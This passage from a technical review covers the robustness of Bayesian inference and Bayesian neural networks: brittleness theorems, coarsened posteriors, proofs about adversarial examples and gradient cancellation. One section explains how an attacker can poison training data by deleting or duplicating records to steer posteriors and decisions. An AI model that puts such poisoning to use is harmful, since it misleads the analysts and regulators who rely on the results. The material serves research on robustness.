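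Inference from a few coin flips is robust to small errors. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, describe a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. If the other coins are fair, the probability of having drawn the always-heads coin is 0.91. If they in fact land tails 51% of the time, the probability is 0.93. An analyst who assumes fair coins and miscounts the bag as 100 coins still gets 0.91.

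Their theorem about moments is harder to apply to real measurements. An analyst fixes the prior distribution of the first k moments of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and leaves everything else open. With fine enough data, the posterior estimate of the mean can then lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Owhadi and Scovel (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas*, worked out how fine is fine enough when the k moments are uniform over their possible values. After one observation known to within δ, the largest possible estimate is at least

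1 − 4e · (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k+1))

For the formula to guarantee an estimate of 0.9, δ must be about 10⁻⁶ if the analyst fixes one moment, and about 10⁻²³ if the analyst fixes five, which is finer than any instrument can measure. The formula gives only a lower bound, so brittleness may appear at a larger δ, but Owhadi and colleagues expect it to disappear at a fixed precision once the analyst fixes enough moments.

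### Is the notion of a small change reasonable?

One objection is that model B places its gap exactly where the observation fell, which someone choosing the model before seeing the data could do only by luck. Owhadi and colleagues reply that sensitivity analysis always involves finding the worst prior given the data, so accepting this objection would mean rejecting the whole method. They also accept that worst cases are not the only measure of robustness, and that one could instead measure how much posteriors differ over typical data sets. The theorem is therefore most worrying when someone can adjust the model after seeing the data.

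Model B is also easy to reject by comparing how well the two models predict the observation. Averaged over the prior, the observation's density is about 0.42 under model A and about 0.0000005 under model B.

Owhadi and colleagues then tested whether ruling out such extreme likelihoods would restore robustness. They estimate the probability that a value between 0 and 1 exceeds 0.75, and the prior information caps this estimate at 50%. Every distribution in the model must give each data point a probability within a factor γ of a reference value. In the limit of fine measurement, the highest possible posterior estimate after n observations is 1/(1 + γ^(−2n)). With γ = 1.1, this is 55% after one observation, 87% after ten and 99.99% after fifty. With γ = 1 it stays at 50%, but then every distribution explains the data equally well, so nobody can learn anything from the data. Accidental errors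 are less of a concern, because reaching the bound requires errors that favour the same conclusion at every data point.

A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give the data, taken over data from the first distribution. Requiring a small divergence does not rule out model B either. For θ = 0.5 and a gap of 0.001, the divergence from A to B is only about 0.015, because data from model A rarely land in the gap. Owhadi and colleagues note that a small divergence keeps posteriors similar over typical large data sets. However, the worst-case sensitivity for a given data set still grows without limit as the data accumulate. In infinite-dimensional models, the divergence between two distributions is also usually infinite.

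### What more data can correct

If the model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution, more data usually correct a bad prior. Suppose the analyst with the bag of coins believes the bag holds a million coins instead of 102. The probability the analyst gives the odd coin rises from 0.1% after ten heads to 99.9% after thirty. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this to models with finitely many parameters, under regularity conditions, as long as the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the true parameters. With infinitely many parameters, convergence can fail even when the prior meets that condition.

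A BNN has finitely many weights, but nobody expects any setting of them to match the source of real images exactly. When a model is misspecified in this way, the posterior typically settles on the model's distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which can still give a badly wrong answer to a particular question. Owhadi and colleagues give the example of fitting a Gaussian to non-Gaussian data. With enough data, the fitted mean and standard deviation will be right. But the Gaussian puts the probability of a value at least six standard deviations from the mean at 2 in a billion, while the true probability could be as high as 1 in 36.

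### Coarsened posteriors

More data can even make a slightly wrong model worse, because the posterior becomes very confident about differences that come only from the misspecification. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose conditioning on a weaker statement. Instead of assuming that the model produced exactly the observed data, the analyst assumes that it produced data whose distribution is close to the observed one. If relative entropy measures the closeness, and the tolerance has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, the result is approximately

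coarsened posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ζ, where ζ = 1/(1 + n/α)

In many models, this is as easy to compute as an ordinary posterior. It treats n observations as if there were nζ of them, and nζ never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson illustrate the method with an experiment that has two outcomes. They test the hypothesis that each outcome has a probability of exactly 0.5 against the alternative that the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The hypothesis is true, but small recording errors shift the observed share of one outcome to 0.51. Miller and Dunson set α = 1,250 to tolerate errors of about 0.02. The table applies their formulas to data with a share of exactly 0.51.

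| Observations | Ordinary posterior probability of 0.5 | Coarsened posterior probability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% |

Coarsening doesn't hide large discrepancies. If the observed share is 0.56, the coarsened posterior gives the hypothesis only about 0.4% after 100,000 observations.

Miller and Dunson also proved that with unlimited data, the coarsened posterior changes continuously with the distribution of the data, as measured by the chosen distance. The theorem holds the prior fixed, but a weaker likelihood also reduces sensitivity to the prior. In the example with a prior weight of 0.001, ζ = 1/2 would change the likelihoods to 0.1 and 0.001, and the component would end with 9% of the posterior instead of 91%. However, a coarsened posterior stays uncertain no matter how much data arrive, which wastes information if the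 model was nearly right.

### Attacks on the training data

The brittleness theorems rely on models that nobody would choose in good faith. Data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, can move the posterior of an ordinary model. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who may only delete or duplicate genuine records. Record i gets a weight wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if the attacker leaves it alone and 2 if the attacker duplicates it:

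poisoned posterior ∝ prior × Π p(recordᵢ | parameters)^wᵢ

The attacker chooses a target posterior and a maximum number of changes, then compares each record's average log-likelihood under the current posterior with its average under the target. Deleting records that fit the current posterior better, and duplicating those that fit the target better, moves the posterior towards the target. The comparison requires only samples from the two posteriors, so the attack works on any model that people can sample from.

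Carreau and colleagues applied the attack to a microcredit trial of 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original analysis estimated the average effect on profit as −4.71, with a 95% credible interval that included zero. Changing 20 records, or 0.12% of the data, moved the estimate to 6.28 with an interval from 0.02 to 12.43, so microcredit appeared to raise profits. In a model of Boston house prices, changing about 7% of the records cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8 and left the effect of a house's age almost unchanged.

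Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, attacked a decision rather than a whole posterior. In their example, a regulator uses radon measurements from 919 homes in Minnesota to decide whether a new home needs treatment, which costs 2,000. The expected health cost without treatment is 2,188, so the regulator should require treatment. Deleting the data from seven homes, all outside the new home's county, lowered the expected health cost to 1,976 and reversed the decision. In a simulated regression, they also showed that an attacker can target the reported uncertainty directly, increasing the posterior variance of a coefficient more than tenfold while barely moving its mean.

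These cases favour the attacker, who knows the data and the model. The microcredit estimate was already uncertain, and Naveiro and colleagues chose a county where the decision was close. Carreau and colleagues found that noisy data with outliers are easier to manipulate. They did not attack neural networks, whose individual weights have no obvious meaning that an attacker could target.

Coarsening would help only partly. Because the microcredit model has a nearly flat prior, raising the likelihood to a power ζ below 1 widens the posterior but hardly moves its centre. With ζ = 1/2, the poisoned estimate would still be about 6.3, but its interval would run from about −2.5 to 15, so the analyst could no longer conclude that microcredit raises profits.

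### What this means for perturbed test inputs

An adversarial example changes the prediction of each network in the posterior predictive, whereas a different prior or training set changes each network's weight in the average. Robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other. In the example with a prior weight of 0.001, if the component and the rest each give the true label more than half the probability on every allowed version of a photograph, their average does too, however the posterior divides its weight between them. Conversely, a posterior that hardly responds to changes in the prior may concentrate on networks that all fail on the same perturbed photograph. The concentration theorems apply whether or not a BNN's posterior is stable.

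A small change in the posterior weakens a robustness guarantee only slightly. If two posteriors differ by at most 0.05 in total variation, their averaged predictions differ by at most 0.05 for every input and label. A model that gives the true label a probability of at least 0.60 on every allowed input would still give it at least 0.55 after such a change. But two posteriors can be far apart even if their priors are close or their training sets differ by only a few records. A proof that one posterior is robust to perturbed inputs therefore may not hold after a small change to the prior or the data.

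In approximate inference, an approximation within 0.05 of the exact posterior in total variation gives predicted probabilities within 0.05 of the exact ones. But if the approximation becomes the prior for the next batch of data, Bayes' rule can magnify its errors, just as it turned 0.001 into 91%. Owhadi and colleagues warn that such repeated updating may be unstable even if each approximation is accurate in total variation.

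A test input does not ordinarily alter the posterior, so an attacker who controls only test inputs cannot exploit this sensitivity. But if the system later trains on the inputs it receives, the same attacker can poison the data. Naveiro and colleagues point out that Bayesian defences that model the attacker have so far dealt only with attacks at prediction time.

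## The proof that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples

Some of the concentration theorems do not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and Gal and Smith use this exception to prove that an idealised BNN has no adversarial examples. They consider two classes and call a prediction confident if the probability of class 1 is above 1 − ε or below ε, and they suggest ε = 0.1. They define an adversarial example as either an input produced by a small change that turns one confident prediction into the opposite one, or an input far from all training data, such as an image of noise, that still gets a confident label.

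### The premises

The word "idealised" covers five premises:

1. No training input has both labels. A smudged digit recorded once as a 1 and once as a 7 would violate this.
2. The architecture has every invariance of the data. If a transformation such as a sideways shift leaves the true label unchanged, it leaves the network's output unchanged too.
3. Every network in the posterior has zero training error, in the strict sense that it gives each training label a probability of exactly 1. By the second premise, it does the same for every transformed copy of a training input. These copies, of which there may be infinitely many, form an augmented training set that only the proof uses.
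4. The predicted probability changes continuously with the input.
5. Outside small balls around the augmented training points, epistemic uncertainty exceeds the entropy of an ε to 1 − ε split, which is 0.47 bits for ε = 0.1.

The third premise is stricter than necessary. The usual output layer can only approach a probability of 1, but the proof still works if the average predicted probability of the correct label is above 1 − ε at each augmented training point.

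To ensure that the model also answers on ordinary inputs, Gal and Smith require every valid input to be a transformed copy of some training input. The second and third premises then imply that the model makes no errors on valid inputs. They also imply a gap between the classes, because a continuous prediction could not jump from 1 to 0 at a shared border.

### The proof

1. Take an augmented training point with label 1. The average prediction there is 1, so by continuity it stays above 0.9 throughout some ball around the point. The radius may differ from point to point.
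2. Every input inside a ball therefore gets the label of the ball's centre, with confidence.
3. Outside all the balls, epistemic uncertainty is above 0.47 bits. Total uncertainty is at least as high, so the average prediction lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and the model abstains.
4. Every input lies either inside some ball or outside all of them, so none gets a confident wrong label.

The fifth premise needs a small repair. Points on the outer edge of the balls lie outside them, so the premise requires a prediction strictly between 0.1 and 0.9 there. But the prediction is continuous and stays above 0.9 right up to the edge (or below 0.1, for the other class), so it cannot enter that range at the edge itself. Using two thresholds fixes this. The balls can keep the 0.9 threshold while the premise requires only 0.29 bits outside them, and a prediction then counts as confident only above 0.95. The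 rest of the proof is unchanged.

Even the repaired premise is demanding. Just outside a ball, where the average probability of the label is still near 0.9, most draws must give the label a probability near 1 while roughly a tenth give it a probability near 0. If all the draws gave it a probability near 0.9, they would agree and epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero.

The fifth premise also assumes much of the conclusion. It rules out confidence everywhere except near points that the model already classifies correctly, so confident errors could occur only near those points. The proof adds only that, by continuity, the model's predictions stay correct in some neighbourhood of each point. The proof also doesn't need a posterior, because it uses epistemic uncertainty only as a lower bound on total uncertainty. Gal and Smith note that a nearest-neighbour classifier that abstains beyond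 a certain distance has no adversarial examples either.

The main limitation, which they acknowledge, is that they do not prove that an idealised BNN exists. They add that some architectures cannot meet the definition because their uncertainty rises too slowly, or not at all, away from the data.

### Two spheres, two training points

With the invariance premise, two training points are enough to cover the concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. Suppose the training set has one point from each sphere. The output of a rotation-invariant network depends only on the length of the input, so a network that fits these two points classifies every point on both spheres correctly. The augmented training set then consists of the two complete spheres, and the balls merge into two shells around them. The idealised BNN is right inside the shells and abstains everywhere else.

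Gal and Smith compare this model with others on the same task.

| Model | On the spheres | Away from the spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | May be confidently wrong | May be confident |
| Rotation-invariant network | Correct | May be confident |
| Idealised BNN without rotation invariance | Abstains on most new points | Abstains |
| Idealised BNN with rotation invariance | Correct | Abstains |

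In the third row, if the balls are small enough to exclude points of the wrong class, the model abstains on practically every new input. In 500 dimensions, random points on the inner sphere almost always lie more than 1 apart, but the outer sphere is only 0.3 away from any of them. A ball large enough to reach another inner point would therefore also contain points from the outer sphere.

An attacker can make even the model in the last row abstain. Its prediction must pass through 50% somewhere between radius 1 and radius 1.3, so moving an inner point outward by less than 0.3 is always enough. Such attacks are easy to construct for real networks. For example, the tests in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) include a version of PGD that maximises predictive entropy.

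### How large the balls can be

Continuity guarantees that each ball has a positive radius, but the radius could be as small as a millionth of a pixel's brightness range. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to perturbations of any specified size. If the predicted probability also changed by at most L per unit of distance, each radius would be at least ε/L. Gal and Smith suggest that such a link between the rate of change and the radius could be worked out, but they do not do so.

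*Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) computes a minimum change an attacker must make to a Gaussian process classifier's input to switch it from one confident classification to another. The bound holds for every possible input. In a small task, telling 3s from 5s in images of 8 × 8 pixels, an attacker must alter at least three pixels to switch a confident classification from 3 to 5 or back.

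The distances between real digits limit how large the balls can be. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) measured the distance from MNIST digits to the nearest digit of another class. In a sample of 10,000, it ranged from 3.03 to 10.18. Balls of different classes cannot overlap, so for the closest pair at least one ball has a radius of 1.52 or less. To contain every change within the customary limit of 0.3 per pixel, a ball would need a radius of 8.4.

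This means that for some digits, the theorem's Euclidean balls cannot cover the usual threat model, which lets each pixel change by up to 0.3. For those digits, the theorem can at best show that the model is either right or abstains. This does not rule out robustness at 0.3 per pixel, since Risse and colleagues found that turning one MNIST digit into another from the dataset changes at least one pixel by 0.88.

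A ball can also be too large, because its radius depends on where the model is confident and the proof doesn't require the true label to stay the same throughout. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 100 MNIST digits by up to 0.3 per pixel to try to change what people see. More than 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit for 21% of the images altered by an automated method and 26% of those edited by hand. The researchers also tested a model certified to give a correct, constant answer on 87% of test images under changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. On hand-edited images within that limit, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. Under the theorem's definition, a constant answer inside a ball always counts as correct, even when people would call it an error.

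### Invariances that nobody can list

The second premise is easy to meet for rotations of a sphere. Gal and Smith acknowledge that for photographs it is very difficult to say which transformations preserve the label. They instead cite a dropout network's test accuracy of more than 99% on MNIST as evidence that networks learn sensible invariances. In an appendix, they show that a model with zero error on the whole data distribution must be invariant in almost every case. But 99% accuracy does not imply zero error, and the concentration theorems still apply to a classifier with a 1% error rate.

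Building in an invariance can also make a network more fragile. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied a task with two training images, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. A linear classifier can separate them with a margin of 2. If it must give the same answer wherever the dot is, it can use only the average brightness, and the margin falls to 2/√d for an image with d pixels, or about 0.07 for a 28 × 28 image. They proved, under certain assumptions, that infinitely wide convolutional networks with full shift invariance learn this fragile boundary, whereas fully connected networks keep the wide margin.

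Shift invariance alone does not force this result, because a rule that compares how far the brightest and darkest pixels are from grey is also shift-invariant and would withstand any change of length up to 0.7. The trained networks do not learn that rule. Singla and colleagues also found that fully connected networks were more robust than shift-invariant ones on MNIST and FashionMNIST. In trained networks, then, the premise that lets the theorem cover new inputs may come with smaller balls.

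### Whether uncertainty rises away from the data

Gal and Smith base the fifth premise on the resemblance between BNNs and Gaussian processes, whose uncertainty can grow with distance from the data. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that uncertainty grows this way. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a simple counterexample, a model that allows only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule out one function, no uncertainty remains anywhere.

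For a Gaussian process, the outcome depends on the kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the correlation depends only on the distance between the inputs. Uncertainty then starts at the same high level everywhere and falls only near training points, much as the theorem requires. Gal and Smith point out that networks with sine units approach this kernel as they grow wider. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLU) instead, and D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of infinitely wide ReLU networks does not follow the data in this way. They used exact inference, so a poor approximation of the posterior did not cause this, and HMC on finite networks gave similar results. When they trained the infinite-width model on pairs of MNIST digits, it was less uncertain about one FashionMNIST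 image than about one test digit.

They also describe a conflict between generalising well and being uncertain away from the data. For data with a repeating pattern, a periodic kernel had about half the test error of the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the range of the data. Building in an invariance, which is the same kind of prior knowledge, also extends the model's confidence to new inputs. This is useful only if the invariance holds for those inputs.

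The problem may be worse in larger networks. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, observed that epistemic uncertainty collapses in large BNNs, the opposite of what theory led them to expect. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) hypothesises that a wide network already behaves like an ensemble internally, which would make separate draws resemble each other. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that even HMC becomes overconfident in unseen regions as networks widen, so the problem isn't confined to crude approximations.

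More favourable evidence comes from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), in which an HMC network trained on CIFAR-10 was better than deep ensembles at recognising images from two other datasets as unfamiliar. But the theorem requires high uncertainty at every point outside the balls, and an attacker will search for points where uncertainty is low.

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, ran such a search against a Gaussian process classifier. They looked for the smallest change that produced a wrong label with about 95% confidence and no more uncertainty than the original input. The search succeeded on every input they tried in five small two-class tasks, and most of the altered images still looked like the originals. BNNs also misclassified many of the altered inputs, often with low uncertainty.

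### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on synthetic digits

Gal and Smith tested how closely a real BNN approaches the ideal. They needed images with a known probability density, so they trained a generator on MNIST that turns two numbers into an image of a digit. They placed a small Gaussian bump at the position of each 0, 1 and 4, and drew 5,000 training images from the resulting distribution. Attacks on an ordinary network moved these images into regions of lower density, and an HMC network was more uncertain where density was lower. Both findings fit the hypothesis that adversarial images lie off the data manifold. However, the dataset contains ambiguous images, so it violates the proof's first premise.

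Next they attacked both networks with an iterated gradient method that had won a 2017 competition. As a control, they also added random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbations.

| Maximum change | Network | Labels changed by attack | Labels changed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% |

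Against the HMC network, the attack did little better than noise. Its predictions also became less confident. At 0.2, their average entropy on attacked images was 0.59, compared with 0.03 for the ordinary network, which gave almost all the probability to its wrong answers.

Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. Each step of the attack followed the gradient of a single fresh draw, so the low success rate may partly reflect a weak attack. Feng and colleagues later attacked HMC networks with several draws per step. Gal and Smith also counted every changed label, but their theorem covers only confident errors.

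Noise at 0.2 changed the HMC network's label almost eight times as often as the ordinary network's, which is a weakness in itself. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes a likely cause. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect the training predictions, and the posterior leaves them as random as the prior did. When noise brightens those pixels, each draw from the posterior multiplies them by different random weights. Ordinary training penalises large weights, which pushes the unused ones towards zero, so the network ignores the corners. The random weights make the draws disagree on unfamiliar inputs, as the theorem requires, but they also spoil predictions on digits that people can still read.

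### Holes in dropout's uncertainty

Gal and Smith repeated the comparison with dropout on MNIST. They laid a grid over the generator's two-dimensional latent space, turned each grid point into an image and measured the epistemic uncertainty for that image. They found "holes", regions far from any training digit where dropout's uncertainty was close to zero but HMC's was not. The fifth premise fails in these regions.

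The holes allow an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker queries the model at each grid point, keeps the points with low uncertainty, and picks those farthest from the training data. In a small test with 15 images, the model labelled 76% of the meaningless images made this way with more than 90% probability, compared with 60% of those made by a gradient attack.

Smith and Gal had seen similar holes and proposed combining several dropout models, since separately trained models are unlikely to have all their holes in the same places. In Gal and Smith's tests, combining four dropout models covered some of the holes. At a maximum change of 0.1, the competition-winning attack changed 26% of labels, down from 37%. At 0.175, it still changed 79%, down from 91%.

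On photographs of cats and dogs, an attacked image had higher epistemic uncertainty than a clean one 63% of the time for one dropout model and 77% for an ensemble of five, where chance would be 50%. Even the ensemble is far from the ideal, in which every successful attack raises uncertainty above a fixed threshold.

### A Bayesian model of the spheres

In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) returned to the concentric spheres with a model simple enough for accurate inference, a logistic regression on the squares of the 500 coordinates. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, so it can separate the spheres perfectly. They trained the model on 1,000 points with several methods, then attacked it by moving points along their own sphere to find the highest probability it gave to the wrong label.

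The table shows some of the results. Each method except the point estimate averages 1,000 sampled or separately trained models. The last column gives the probability of the wrong label when a second set of 1,000 models classifies the points found by attacking the first set.

| Method | Average probability of true label, new points | Wrong label, worst point found | Same attack, fresh models |
|---|---|---|---|
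| Point estimate | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Models trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Posterior sampling, symmetric prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

The point estimate classified all 100,000 new points correctly, yet the attack found a point where this estimate gave the wrong label a probability close to 1. Training many models on resampled data barely helped, because they all made the same mistake. Posterior sampling also gave a wrong answer at its worst point, but with a probability of only 0.558, so a model that abstains below 0.9 would not have answered. Most of that error came from the particular sample of models, since a fresh sample gave the wrong label a probability of only 0.205 at the same points. But a fresh sample may have its own worst points elsewhere.

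The symmetric prior assumes that the 500 weights are similar, but does not force them to be equal as full rotation invariance would. With this prior, the model was right even at the worst point the attack found, and was more confident on ordinary points. Invariance helped, as Gal and Smith's argument predicts, but Bekasov and Murray chose the prior because they already knew that the answer was a sphere. They expect the choice of prior to matter even more in deep networks, where nobody knows the symmetries as well.

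## Why input gradients can cancel when a posterior is averaged

In Gal and Smith's proof, the model can abstain when it is uncertain. Another argument is that the averaged prediction may itself resist gradient-based attacks. Networks that fit the same data can slope in opposite directions away from the data manifold, so averaging them might cancel the slopes and leave an attack no gradient to follow. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that this happens on any smooth data manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues later proved it for Gaussian processes and infinitely wide BNNs, but only for data on a linear subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin.

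### Slopes that the data leave open

Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ = 0 for every training input. A network that fits the data perfectly could compute

f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₁) + v·x₂

and choose the class by the sign of f. The data determine g but not v, because v has no effect while x₂ is zero. If g(x₁) = 1 and v = 5, the output reaches zero at x₂ = −0.2, and any larger move in that direction flips the class. The flip always comes at a distance of |g|/|v|, so a perfectly accurate network can be arbitrarily easy to attack.

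A network with v = −5 fits the data equally well, but its prediction flips when x₂ moves in the opposite direction. The average of the two networks is g(x₁), which does not depend on x₂.

Ordinary training does produce such slopes. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights only in directions that the training inputs span, so the perpendicular part of each weight keeps its random initial value. They proved that the perpendicular slope at any point on the subspace is very likely to be at least

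√(kℓ / 2md)

where k of the m hidden units are active and ℓ of the d input directions are perpendicular to the data. If half the units are active and 80% of the directions are perpendicular, this is 0.45.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving in one perpendicular direction can flip the predicted label of every input on the subspace, although the distance needed varies. The proof requires a very narrow network. If 784-pixel images lay in a 153-dimensional subspace, the network could have at most three hidden units. They attribute this restriction to their proof technique, and they observed similar behaviour in deeper networks.

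### The gap in the original argument

Carbone and colleagues considered an infinitely wide network with unlimited training data, so that every network drawn from the posterior fits the data manifold perfectly. They showed that for every such network with a slope perpendicular to the manifold at some point, another has the same outputs on the manifold and the opposite slope at that point. They argued that the two networks, which fit the data equally well, have the same posterior weight under an uninformative prior, so these slopes cancel in the posterior average.

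Input gradients may not cancel even if every network has a counterpart with the opposite gradient. If networks with slope +5 have twice the total posterior probability of those with slope −5, the average slope is 5/3. In the later paper, the same six researchers acknowledge that the two sets must be equally probable and describe their 2020 result as a conjecture.

The 2020 result also concerns the gradient of the loss, which can vanish without any averaging. A smooth loss that is never negative has a minimum wherever it equals zero, and its gradient is zero at a minimum. A single network with zero loss on an input therefore has a zero loss gradient there, even if v = 5. Real networks come close to zero loss. When a two-class network gives the true label a probability of 0.999, the gradient of its loss is a thousandth of the gradient of its raw output, the number it converts into a probability.

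This is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients are too small or misleading for an attack to find them. An attacker can get around it by using the gradient of the raw output instead. FGSM may not need that change, because it uses only the sign of each gradient component. As Carbone and colleagues note, a tiny gradient can still produce an effective attack if its sign is meaningful. Bortolussi and colleagues' theorem is more informative because it is stated for the raw output.

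### The theorem and its proof

After n observations, the posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel values:

m(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, y contains the observed outputs, and σ² is the variance of the observation noise. The weights αᵢ do not depend on the test input x.

The theorem assumes that the prior mean is zero, that the training inputs and x lie on a linear subspace, and that the kernel is a smooth function h of either the dot product of two inputs or the distance between them. The posterior mean then has zero slope at x in every direction perpendicular to the subspace:

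1. Let u be a perpendicular direction. Then u·x = 0, and u·xᵢ = 0 for every training input.
2. The weights are fixed, so the slope of m in direction u is the weighted sum of the slopes of the kernel values k(x, xᵢ).
3. If k(x, xᵢ) = h(x·xᵢ), its slope is h′(x·xᵢ) multiplied by u·xᵢ, which is zero.
4. If k(x, xᵢ) = h(|x − xᵢ|²), its slope is 2h′(|x − xᵢ|²) multiplied by u·(x − xᵢ), which is also zero.
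5. Every term is zero, so the sum is zero for any labels and any number of training points.

The kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected BNN depends on the dot product of the two inputs and their lengths, so the same steps apply. They also apply to classification, where the posterior mean of the raw output is still a weighted sum of kernel values.

Bortolussi and colleagues state the kernel conditions more broadly than their proof supports. They allow kernels based on any power above 1 of the coordinate differences, but on an arbitrary subspace the argument works only for squares. For example, if the data lie on a line in the direction (1, 2), the perpendicular direction is (2, −1), and fourth powers give 2·1³ − 1·2³ = −6 instead of the required zero. They also include convolutional networks, whose kernels may weight pixels differently, and unequal weights can prevent the cancellation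 in step 3. Izmailov and colleagues found that the relevant condition for those networks is whether the small patches that the filters process lie in a subspace.

The result also follows more directly from independence. Under these kernels, the perpendicular slope at x is uncorrelated with the function's values everywhere on the subspace, and in a Gaussian process this makes it independent of them. The training data therefore contain no information about the slope, so its posterior is the same as its prior, with mean zero. Independence also means that neither the average loss nor the averaged probability has a perpendicular gradient at x, so it doesn't matter here which one the attacker follows.

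The same reasoning works without infinite width. Izmailov and colleagues proved that if the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variance, the posterior of their perpendicular parts equals the prior. Reversing the sign of all those parts gives an equally probable network with the same outputs on the subspace and the opposite perpendicular slope. The 2020 argument lacked this pairing, which makes the perpendicular slope average to zero.

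### A point estimate with the same gradient

Kernel ridge regression is a method without a prior or a posterior. It chooses the single function that minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

where the norm ‖f‖ comes from the kernel and is larger for less smooth functions. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, set out the long-known result that with λ = σ²/n, this function is exactly the posterior mean of Gaussian process regression. Someone who uses it gets the same predictions, the same zero gradient and the same adversarial examples as someone who averages over a posterior.

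Symmetry explains why a single function can have this property. In the example with data on the line x₂ = 0, reflecting a function across the line changes neither its fit nor its norm. Only one function attains the minimum, so it must be symmetric about the line, and a smooth symmetric function has zero slope in the x₂ direction there.

Averaging does not cancel the gradients without symmetry around zero. If the prior for v had mean 3 instead of 0, no amount of data on the line would change that mean, and the averaged network would keep a slope of 3.

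For neural networks, a point estimate can even do better than the average. Izmailov and colleagues show that the most probable weights have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so moving an input off the subspace doesn't change the output, however far it moves. Ordinary training approaches this setting if it penalises large weights for long enough. Melamed and colleagues proved that each training step then multiplies the perpendicular components by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, they shrink to less than 1% of their initial size after 5,000 steps. Starting from smaller random weights also makes these components smaller.

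Averaging over distributions other than the posterior can also cancel the gradients. Carbone and colleagues expected that training many models on resampled data would give no protection, since resampling varies the models only along the data. But if each network also starts from its own random weights, the slopes perpendicular to the data vary too. In the networks that Melamed and colleagues analysed, the weight components perpendicular to the data are drawn symmetrically around zero, and training doesn't change them unless there is a regularization penalty. The perpendicular slopes therefore cancel on average, as they do for a posterior.

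### What a finite step can do

A zero gradient describes the prediction only at the starting point, but an attacker can move the input a finite distance. Whether that move succeeds depends on the kernel.

In a favourable case, the kernel is the squared exponential exp(−|x − x′|²/2) and the data again lie on the line x₂ = 0. Moving the test input off the line multiplies every kernel value by the same factor, so

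m(x₁, x₂) = exp(−x₂²/2) · m(x₁, 0)

The mean shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. The table shows this above a training point with output 1 and no observation noise.

| Distance from the line | Posterior mean | Draws with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.14 | 45% |

The average keeps the correct sign even where nearly half of the draws are wrong. The contrast between the average and individual draws grows with the number of perpendicular directions. If there are 100, and each draw has a random slope with standard deviation 1 in each direction, a draw's total slope is about 10. A draw with output 1 then flips sign at a distance of roughly 0.1 in its own worst direction, but the exact posterior mean never flips.

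Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the mean of the slope vanishes but its variance does not. The posterior of the slope equals its prior, so more data on the subspace do not reduce that variance. Averaging n draws reduces the slope only by a factor of √n. In the example with 100 directions, 25 draws would leave a slope of about 2, enough to flip the average at a distance of roughly 0.5. An attacker who knows the 25 stored networks can find the direction of this remaining slope.

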